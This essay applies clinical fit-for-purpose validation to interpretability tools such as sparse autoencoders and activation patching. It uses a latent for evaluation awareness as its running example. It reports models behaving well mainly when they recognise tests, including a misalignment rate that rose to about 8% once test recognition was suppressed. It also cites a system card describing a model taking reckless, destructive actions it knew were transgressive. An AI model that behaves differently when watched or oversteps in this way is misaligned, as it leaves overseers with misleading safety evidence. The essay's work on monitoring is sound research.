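# Fit-for-purpose validation as a standard for interpretability tools

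## What validation means in measurement science, and which interpretability tools it would cover

Fit-for-purpose validation means showing by experiment that a measurement method performs well enough for one stated use. Clinical and pharmaceutical laboratories work this way because every method they use has some error. They measure the error, compare it with what the use can tolerate, and require stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

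Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Some of its measurement methods break a language model's internal activity into candidate concepts, and others trace which parts of the model contributed to a particular answer. The field has no settled way to decide when such a method is good enough to act on. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list several calls for firmer standards but find no approach that researchers widely accept and consistently enforce.

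Researchers disagree about how far to rely on current interpretability tools. Some would wait for better methods. Lee Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), argues that dictionary methods, the family that includes sparse autoencoders, are in "crisis" in Thomas Kuhn's sense, meaning that they have accumulated anomalies they cannot resolve. The first is that they lack a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which is what they are meant to find. Sharkey still expects some progress from current methods but thinks the field needs new concepts. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is blunter. It recalls a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their usual techniques to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely, and fail to find its structure. It also describes a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix.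 Someone without the concept of entropy would mistake this quantity for a mixture of two unrelated things, and more careful measurement would not correct the mistake.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the related worry that tools that decompose a network's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model's own computations use. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that the field should keep aiming for full understanding, partly because people who know why a safety method works have some warning before it fails. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and work up to stricter ones.

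*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, points to useful results that rest on a very incomplete understanding of the model. In one example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A fairly crude tool was enough to show that the 0% figure was misleading. The Google DeepMind interpretability team, which wrote the paper, still cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders because it judged them not useful enough to justify the effort the field was spending on them. It also regrets spending much of 2024 reducing their error without knowing how low it needed to be, and asks what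 a given error would show about what the tool can do.

Both sides accept that the tools make errors, but they disagree about whether the errors matter, which depends on how the tools are used. Some objections, though, concern what a tool measures rather than how accurately it measures it. Apollo Research, for example, suspects that sparse autoencoders find the wrong kind of thing. If so, making them more precise would not fix that. Laboratory practice treats these two kinds of objection separately, which is a good reason to try applying it to interpretability tools.

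### What a laboratory means by validation

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) points out that a claim such as "this part of the model writes the decision to refuse" is first of all a report about a measurement, though it sounds like a report about the model. A faulty measurement tends to return a plausible number instead of an error message. Laboratories have the same problem with assays, their procedures for measuring a substance in a sample.

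Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues (2010), in *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs*, start from the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) definition of validation, which is confirming by examination, with objective evidence, that a method meets "the particular requirements for a specific intended use". In the process they describe, researchers define the purpose and agree on target values or acceptance limits, meaning the largest errors the purpose can tolerate. They also test the assay's performance experimentally and compare the results with those requirements. If the performance is good enough, the assay is fit for that purpose. If it falls short, the assay may still be fit for a different one. For example, an assay that can detect a doubling might be enough to show that a drug has reached its target but be useless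 for adjusting one patient's dose.

Cummings and colleagues say that a laboratory that checks its assay against preset limits, without a specific use in mind, has not validated it under the ISO definition, although the check can show that the assay is working properly and help to find faults. How much proof they require depends on where the measurement falls between a research tool and a clinical end point. They also expect that if problems arise in routine use, the laboratory may have to return to any earlier stage, including the choice of assay.

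An assay can perform very well and still measure something of no interest, so medicine has three criteria for a biomarker, a measurable sign of some process in the body. *A unified classification approach rating clinical utility of protein biomarkers* (Bernhardt, Tiedt and colleagues, 2023) defines each separately. For neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve fibres release, analytical validation concerns whether the assay measures the protein accurately and reliably. Qualification concerns whether the level means what people claim it means, for instance that it forecasts the course of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Formally, qualification is a regulator's conclusion that a marker supports a specific interpretation within a stated context of use, a written account of what the measurement is for. Utility concerns whether knowing the level adds anything to the patient's care.

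A good answer to one question does not answer the next. *Qualification to regulators is what validation means to scientists* calls analytical validation the easier part because it has systematic criteria, while qualification covers every way a marker might not mean what its users think. As the title indicates, scientists who ask whether a measure is "valid" are often asking what a regulator would call a question of qualification.

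Interpretability researchers have begun to draw similar lines. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, keep four outcomes apart:

- recoverability: whether the method recovers the structure it is after, where somebody has specified that structure;
- semantic interpretability: whether the description of a feature predicts when it is active or what it does;
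- mechanistic faithfulness: whether the explanation identifies computations that the original model uses;
- behavioural utility: whether the method helps with a stated task.

Recoverability is close to analytical validity, and semantic interpretability and mechanistic faithfulness together correspond to qualification. The match is loose, but the practical consequence is the same as in medicine. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role inside the model is false.

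Analytical validation relies mainly on four terms, which a laboratory balance can illustrate. If a technician puts a certified 100 g weight on the pan ten times, the readings might average 100.3 g. Trueness is how close that average is to the reference value, and the 0.3 g difference is the bias. Precision is how closely the ten readings agree with one another, whether or not they are correct. Measurement uncertainty is the range of values she could reasonably attribute to an unknown sample, say 52.4 g plus or minus 0.1 g, after correcting for the bias and allowing for other possible errors. The limit of detection is the smallest mass she can reliably distinguish from an empty pan. If the reading for an empty pan fluctuates by a few hundredths of a gram, a single grain of salt is below that limit.

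Weighing the sample a hundred times would average out the scatter but leave the bias unchanged. For that reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts special value on independent measurements that use different instruments or physical principles.

### The tools

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, that it revises layer by layer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions.

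The input to an SAE is the activation vector $h$ from one chosen place in the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns $h$, which has $d$ entries, into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$, $b_{\text{in}}$, $D$ and $b$ are the SAE's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ in the basic version sets negative values to zero. Each column of $D$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in the current activation. Each entry of $z$, together with its direction, is called a latent. If $h$ has 4,096 entries and the dictionary is eight times as large, there are 32,768 latents, of which only a few should be active at once. SAEs that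 fix the number of active latents commonly allow between 32 and 150.

Training adjusts the SAE over a large body of text so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term sums the sizes of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Counting the active latents would penalise them more directly, but the count provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum also shrinks activations where a feature is clearly present. Several later designs avoid this, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. The formula does not reward an SAE for finding concepts that the model uses or concepts that people understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses the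 second of these limits.

For each activation, a trained SAE gives a short list of active latents with their strengths, a reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and a remainder $h - \hat{h}$ that the dictionary did not capture. The latents start without names. Since no one can describe tens of thousands of them by hand, researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is active and prompt a large language model to explain the pattern, typically in a one-sentence label. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) traces this practice through the literature. To score the label, researchers give it to a language model and test how well that model predicts the latent's activation on new text. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects that this score mixes up how interpretable the latent is with how well the labelling and scoring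 went.

*What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* uses the thermometer as a comparison. A thermometer gives a number that everyone understands the same way and that predicts, across many settings, which of two touching objects will cool. The essay expresses doubt that a network trained to imitate human explanations would be an instrument in that sense, just as a network trained on people's reports of how hot things feel would not be. By that standard, an SAE with labels is two instruments. The activation of a latent is at least a number, and the same dictionary gives the same number each time it is run on the same text. The label is a sentence written by another model, which adds its own errors, and most of the claims people care about depend on the label.

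An SAE describes the state of a model at one point and leaves open how the model got from there to the next. A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. Researchers feed it the input $x$ to one component, usually the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that transforms each token's vector separately, and train it to produce that component's output:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}), \quad \hat{y} = Dz + b$$

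Its latents therefore represent steps in a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders gives researchers a replacement model, which imitates the original but has visible parts. An attribution graph maps how the replacement model processes a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. Between two latents, that is the activation of the source multiplied by the strength of the connection. The multiplication works only because researchers hold the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, at their values from the original run. In a well-known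 example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the prompt concerns the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph leads from latents for Dallas through latents for Texas to the answer, Austin. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* observes that the latents in such a graph belong to the transcoder, and that inferences from the replacement model to the original depend on how similar the two are.

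Activation patching is an intervention on the original model. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say a "clean" one about the capital of France and a "corrupted" one about the capital of Italy. She runs both, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with the activation of one component, $k$, swapped for its value from the clean run. In the notation of Lan and colleagues, the effect is

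$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted prompt, and $F$ a score such as how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". Researchers usually take a large value as evidence that $k$ contributes to the behaviour. Repeating the swap over many components yields a candidate circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Ablation is a simpler relative, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, and looks at what breaks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, always on a specified range of inputs.

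To change an SAE's latent activations from $z$ to $z'$, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend setting $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, which keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Substituting the reconstruction $Dz' + b$ would remove that part too, so the measured effect would combine the edit with the SAE's own error.

The kind of reading a tool gives determines which laboratory validation checks apply to it. Cummings and colleagues describe a definitive quantitative assay as one with a fully characterised reference standard, and its validation has to cover accuracy. An assay that reports a continuous number without a calibration standard is quasi-quantitative, and its core checks cover only precision, sensitivity, specificity (response to the target and not to other things) and working range. Their example is a cell-death test whose kit includes a positive control but no standard, so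 it reports results in units of absorbed light. A yes-or-no test is qualitative, and its validation depends mainly on positive and negative controls.

Under this scheme, latent activations, attribution graph edges and patching effects look quasi-quantitative. They are continuous numbers in units specific to one dictionary or model, and ordinary language models have no reference standard to compare them with. A label applied as a verdict, such as "this text involves deception", is closer to a qualitative test. The shorter list of characteristics to verify does not lower the standard for validation. Cummings and colleagues remark that assays with fewer characteristics to verify perhaps have an even greater need to reach the clinic early, because their validation may hardly be able to begin without real patient samples.

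## Stating the intended use before testing the tool

The ISO definition ties validation to a specific use, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme on the same principle. A company or research group can ask the FDA to qualify a biomarker for one stated use in drug development. If the agency agrees, other companies can rely on the biomarker for that use without having to show again that it is suitable.

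### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

An applicant begins by writing a context of use. The FDA's *Context of Use* page divides this statement into two parts, the biomarker's category and its intended use. The seven categories come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a shared glossary. For example, a diagnostic biomarker detects a disease, a prognostic one forecasts its course, and a safety one indicates toxic effects. One of the FDA's sample statements covers a safety biomarker for detecting sudden drug-induced changes in the kidney tubules of male rats, so it does not support using the marker in female rats or in people.

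The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) limits the statement of intended use to 500 characters and asks for a decision tree showing how the biomarker reading will be used, including any cutoffs. The agency's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists frequent mistakes, such as trying to cover several diseases at once, forgetting to specify the patients, or failing to show any benefit over markers already in use.

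Total kidney volume, the combined volume of both kidneys, shows how narrow a qualified use can be. In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, cysts enlarge the kidneys and kidney function declines. Under the FDA's *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume*, researchers can measure total kidney volume at the start of a trial to choose patients aged 12 or over who are at high risk of losing kidney function, defined as a confirmed 30% fall in their estimated filtration rate. The agency considers other uses case by case.

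Kidney volume could be good enough for choosing patients for a drug trial but misleading as evidence that the drug works, even if the scan is equally precise in both uses. To choose patients, researchers only need volume to predict decline reasonably well. If it predicts badly, they enrol people whose disease moves too slowly to reveal the drug's effect, but they can partly make up for this by recalculating the sample size midway. To show that the drug works, a change in volume would have to predict a change in how patients fare, and a drug might shrink the kidneys without preserving their function.

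The context of use therefore "drives the level of evidence needed" (FDA, *Context of Use Transcript*). The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* describes three stages of qualification: a letter of intent, a plan that identifies gaps in the evidence and proposes ways to fill them, and a full package on which the agency bases its decision. In its draft framework *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the FDA asks for analytical validation of the test and for clinical validation, meaning evidence from several independent sources that the marker is related to the outcome of interest. It sets no numerical threshold for how strong that relation must be. The agency may accept more uncertainty where the benefits of using a marker far outweigh the risks, or where other safeguards would catch its mistakes.

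The draft also calls for weighing the harm each kind of mistake could cause. If a safety biomarker misses early toxicity, trial participants may suffer serious reactions. If it signals toxicity that isn't there, a promising drug may never reach patients. Running the marker alongside existing safety checks reduces both risks. An applicant without enough evidence for an ambitious use can start with a limited one, such as choosing doses, while collecting evidence for a broader one.

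This process takes time. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* reports that the FDA had accepted 61 projects into the programme by July 2025. Only five were for surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the outcome patients care about. Developing a qualification plan took a median of nearly four years for those five and 31 months for the others. Interpretability researchers could not copy the whole procedure, because a laboratory may release several models in the time it takes to write one plan.

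Writing the statement takes much less work than the formal process and is useful outside it too. *The development process of ‘fit-for-purpose’ imaging biomarkers to characterize the tumor microenvironment* (Eertink, Bahce and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for exploratory markers that guide early drug trials and will never go to a regulator for approval. The paper still calls for a minimum of evidence that such a marker is reliable and accurate enough for its purpose.

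The FDA's separation of a biomarker from the test that measures it is harder to transfer to interpretability. The FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* explains that the agency qualifies the biomarker and not the test, so a company can switch to another validated test that performs similarly. Different scanners can measure the same kidney volume, but a latent exists only in one dictionary, and it is an open question whether it corresponds to anything a different tool could also measure.

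### Five classes of assay

The scheme that Cummings and colleagues use to match validation checks to kinds of reading has five classes in all, two of them qualitative.

| Class | What gives the reading its meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive quantitative | Fully characterised standards that represent the biomarker | Mass spectrometry |
| Relative quantitative | Standards that represent the biomarker only partly | Antibody-based tests for many of the body's own proteins |
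| Quasi-quantitative | No calibration standard, but a continuous response | The cell-death test that reports absorbed light |
| Qualitative, ordinal | A scale of discrete scores | Grading the staining of a tissue sample |
| Qualitative, nominal | A yes-or-no result | Presence or absence of a gene product |

A latent's activation is quasi-quantitative because it varies continuously but nobody can say that a reading of 8 represents twice as much of anything as a reading of 4. Transcripts in which the model openly writes that it suspects a test could serve as positive controls, since they show that suspicion was present. They would not move the activation up a class, because even a partly representative calibration standard has to contain known amounts of what is being measured.

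Cummings and colleagues found positive controls of limited value in their cell-death test because the supplied material came in a clean buffer, unlike patients' blood. Their main check was to reanalyse real patient samples. Prompts that announce a test in plain words have the same weakness as the clean buffer, but repeating the measurement would not help much here because it would give the same number. A useful repeat would have to vary something, such as the training run that produced the dictionary.

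A tool's class can also change with its use. If a researcher sets a cutoff and acts only on whether the activation exceeds it, the test is nominal and needs negative controls as well as positive ones. For qualitative diagnostic tests with no existing validation data, Cummings and colleagues cite a recommendation to analyse at least 50 positive and 50 negative specimens over 10 to 20 days.

### One latent, three uses

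Suppose a laboratory has trained an SAE on a middle layer of a language model, and an automated labeller has labelled one latent "the model suspects a test". The laboratory cares about this because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. For each transcript, the researchers record the latent's highest activation on any token the model wrote. A false positive is a high reading on a transcript where the model did not suspect a test, and a false negative is a low reading where it did.

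The first possible use is to suggest hypotheses to a researcher. A context of use, adapted from the FDA's format, might be:

> This exploratory marker is intended to help plan experiments by suggesting which details of a scenario lead the model to suspect a test. It is read from activations on transcripts of alignment tests run on one development version. A researcher decides which suggestions to follow up, and does not base any conclusion about the model on the reading alone.

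With a false positive, the researcher wastes an experiment or two. For example, the latent may be active on anything laid out like an exam question, and she finds that changing the layout doesn't change the model's behaviour. With a false negative, she overlooks a real clue, but she is no worse off than she would have been without the tool. Both errors do little harm only if she runs the experiment. If she reports the suggestion as a finding instead, she is using the latent for something the statement does not cover.

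The second use is to pick transcripts for human review:

> The tool is a monitoring marker for selecting transcripts to review. It uses the model's activations on all alignment-test transcripts from the current development version where the model behaved well and its written reasoning does not mention a test. Transcripts that score above a preset cutoff go to a reviewer, who decides whether the scenario was recognisable as a test and needs rebuilding.

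Here a false positive wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Thousands of them would use up the whole review budget, and their number depends partly on how rare real suspicion is. A false negative leaves a flawed scenario in the test suite, where it keeps producing reassuring results. The laboratory can limit this by also reviewing a random sample of the transcripts below the cutoff.

The third use is to support a statement in a release decision:

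> The laboratory will read this safety marker from the release candidate's activations on every transcript from its final alignment tests. The marker is meant to show that the model seldom suspected it was being tested, and the laboratory will consider it alongside other evidence when deciding on release. If few enough transcripts score above a preset cutoff, the laboratory will treat good behaviour in the tests as evidence of how the model will behave in use.

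False positives would lead the laboratory to distrust sound tests, so it might delay the release or rebuild scenarios unnecessarily. False negatives could lead it to release a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. In the other two uses, somebody acts on a high reading and then looks further, but here the laboratory is reassured by low readings. The latent's false negatives therefore matter most, and nobody is scheduled to review the transcripts where they occur.

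The three uses resemble the categories of cancer biomarkers described in *Confronting the Care Delivery Challenges Arising from Precision Medicine* (Kohn and Ivy, 2016). Exploratory markers help screen for effects that are not yet established. Researchers include integrated markers in a trial to test a hypothesis and validate the markers for later use. Integral markers determine which patients enter a trial or which treatment they receive, and they must meet the strictest standards. The middle category fits the latent least well, because using it to choose what a reviewer reads already has consequences.

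The FDA's advice to begin with a limited use would also need some care here. A researcher who spends a year following up high readings will learn a lot about the latent's false positives but very little about its false negatives, because she rarely looks at transcripts with low readings. The release decision depends on the false negatives. Checking a random sample of low readings by another method from the start would make her early experience much more useful for that decision.

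### Sparse autoencoders judged by use

Published verdicts on SAEs already differ according to what researchers used them for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most negative results come from acting on concepts specified beforehand, and the positive ones from discovering concepts that nobody had specified.

Detection is the clearest case of acting on a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The latents gave no consistent advantage, even when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objects that using the same layer for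 every task is unfair to SAEs, because a concept may match a few latents at one layer and not at another.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making the model include a chosen concept in its answers.

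As an example of discovery, Peng and colleagues describe a study of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model turn each into a hypothesis. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

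Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts a detector that relies on it at a disadvantage. Second, an unreliable latent does more harm in detection, where its errors become errors in the result, than in discovery, where researchers can check the hypothesis without it. They can label the headlines for the concept directly and test whether it predicts engagement.

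That check catches bad hypotheses but cannot recover good ones that the dictionary did not produce. It is also easier for headlines than for the latent in the running example, because a reader can see whether a headline mentions a protest but cannot see a suspicion that the model left out of the transcript. The researcher would have to change the supposed clue and watch what the model does, which is why the procedure in the first context of use includes an experiment.

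Google DeepMind's negative results, which contributed to its decision to cut back SAE research, also concern a known concept. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 examples from different datasets with jailbreaks absent from training. The last group mattered most because the researchers expected a classifier based on a few meaningful latents to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

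They compared it with a linear probe, which learns a single weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

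A single latent could not fit the training set. A classifier that used about 20 latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that the task needed.

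The same SAEs were useful for finding a flaw in the data. Early in the project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. The team cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods, so an SAE may not be necessary for this job. But it was good enough here, and the researchers doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

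The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that the harmful-intent experiment is weak evidence about how good the SAEs are, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. In the same exchange, a member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the linear probe. The experiment is much stronger as a test of fitness for one use. For detecting harmful intent in this setting, the linear probe is the better choice when labelled examples are available.

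The labelled examples are an important condition. Marks thinks interpretability will be most valuable where people know what they are looking for but cannot collect data that isolates it. Peng and colleagues' two categories do not separate this case. He cites a task in which researchers removed the influence of gender from a classifier without any labels for gender, though he grants that deleting gendered words later worked well too. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could be a harder case of this kind. A laboratory can label transcripts where the model mentions a test, but it has no obvious source of labels for silent suspicion, and a probe trained on those transcripts might detect only talk about tests. The DeepMind result is therefore a good reason to try a probe for the second and third uses, but it does not settle which tool would do better.

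### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has a section on "white-box" analyses, which examine a model's internals. One part covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled these transcripts, using SAE latents for concepts such as deception and awareness of evaluation. This is close to the second use of the hypothetical latent. That part's heading includes the material and the activity, but a full context of use would also include the cutoff, the decision that follows a flag, and the consequences of a miss.

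Anthropic also looked for internal representations suggesting that the model recognised an evaluation without saying so. It then suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Much as in the first use, Anthropic used the reading to form a hypothesis and an experiment to test it.

A sentence in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to the third. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The sentence is part of a summary of how well aligned the model is, and it doesn't include any decision that depends on this finding. Someone judging the model could still mistake a clumsy error for a deliberate act if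 the latents respond only to the topic of wrongdoing, or mistake deliberate misconduct for an error if the latents miss real awareness.

When Anthropic explains its release decisions and risk ratings, it mostly cites evidence other than readings from inside the model. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, says Anthropic restricted access to that model because of its cybersecurity abilities. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Internal readings may also have influenced these judgements. If they did, a stated context of use would let readers see how much a "low" rating depends on those readings being correct.

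## Whether there is a well-defined quantity to measure

In a context of use, a laboratory states the purpose of a reading. To test the reading's accuracy, it must also know which quantity the reading represents. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines this quantity, the measurand, as the "quantity intended to be measured". It adds that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use.

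### How laboratories define a measurand

When a doctor orders a test for "sodium", the measurand is the concentration of sodium ions in one person's blood plasma at a given time, which might be 143 millimoles per litre. JCGM warns against using the name of a substance for the measurand, because a substance is not a quantity. "Deception" and "suspicion of a test" are not quantities either, so to measure one of them, a researcher would have to specify an amount of something in a particular part of a model, on particular text.

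Every definition leaves out some detail. If the doctor's order for a sodium test does not mention plasma, the right answer could be the concentration in plasma or the lower one in whole blood, since red cells contain little sodium. Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from this missing detail. Reducing it requires a fuller definition rather than a better instrument.

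Some quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them. The University of Lisbon's *Environmental Chemical Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of lead in clay. The total lead in a sample is the same however a chemist measures it. Acid-extractable lead is the amount that comes out when she boils the clay in 5% nitric acid for 30 minutes, and with a stronger acid she would measure a different quantity. CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, calls this a method-defined measurand, and only results from the same procedure are comparable. Such quantities can be very useful. Even pH depends partly on a convention, because no thermodynamically valid method can measure the activity of hydrogen ions alone.

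CCQM accepts a method-defined measurand for international comparisons only if, among other conditions, laboratories have agreed on the procedure internationally and it gives a reference point that stays stable over time and does not depend on one specific material. The activity of several enzymes meets these conditions. Protein in blood, measured with antibody-based kits, fails because results differ from kit to kit. Total protein in food by the Kjeldahl method also fails, because the chemist measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a conversion factor that depends on the type of food. CCQM's remedy is to narrow the measurand, in this case to the amount of nitrogen. The narrower measurement is sound, but people who buy food usually want to know about the protein.

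### What an interpretability tool might be measuring

A high reading on the latent labelled "the model suspects a test" could be evidence of at least four things, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

They may mean a true feature, a unit that the model itself uses to represent that it is being tested. The field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, as Sharkey complains, so in practice "true feature" often means whatever an ideal dictionary would find. That definition depends on the tool, even though a true feature sounds like a property of the model and not of the SAE.

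They may instead mean that a human concept is present, for example that the transcript mentions an exam. People can judge this without an SAE, and their disagreements about borderline cases can be used to estimate the definitional uncertainty. This does not work for suspicion that the model does not express.

A causal effect is a method-defined measurand, the change in a score when a researcher alters one component in a stated way on stated prompts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt and which score they use. Until researchers fix those choices, they may be measuring different quantities under the same name. Defining the effect of an attention head requires only the original model, but defining the effect of a latent also requires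 the dictionary.

The last candidate is a later behaviour, such as whether the model would act worse if the scenario looked less like a test. Researchers can define and measure this without an interpretability tool by rewriting the scenario and running the model many times. They still have to decide which rewrites remove the test cues without otherwise changing the situation.

A laboratory could follow CCQM's advice and narrow the measurand to the activation of one numbered latent in one published dictionary. That quantity has almost no definitional uncertainty, but it shares the weakness of the antibody kits, because another dictionary may contain nothing that corresponds to it. When Anthropic writes that a model is aware that its actions are transgressive, the claim is about the model rather than one latent, much as the claim on a food label is about protein.

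### Evidence against a single correct answer

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features do not break down further. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a new latent improved the reconstruction, it added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the new latent duplicated it. The larger dictionaries had latents of both kinds.

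To see whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A latent for Einstein split into latents such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty helps to explain why SAEs learn such compounds. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can describe any combination, but two must be active each time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so they incur a smaller penalty although they add no information. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

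The missing latents are not very worrying by themselves, since an incomplete dictionary can still be correct about the features it includes. The compounds matter more, because if "blue square" is one feature in one dictionary and two in another, what counts as a feature depends on a training setting.

Circuits have a similar problem even when the measurements are sound. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They looked for every explanation of the network that met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits reproduced its output perfectly, and a single circuit allowed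 several consistent interpretations of what its neurons represented. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network perfectly under interventions, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place in the network.

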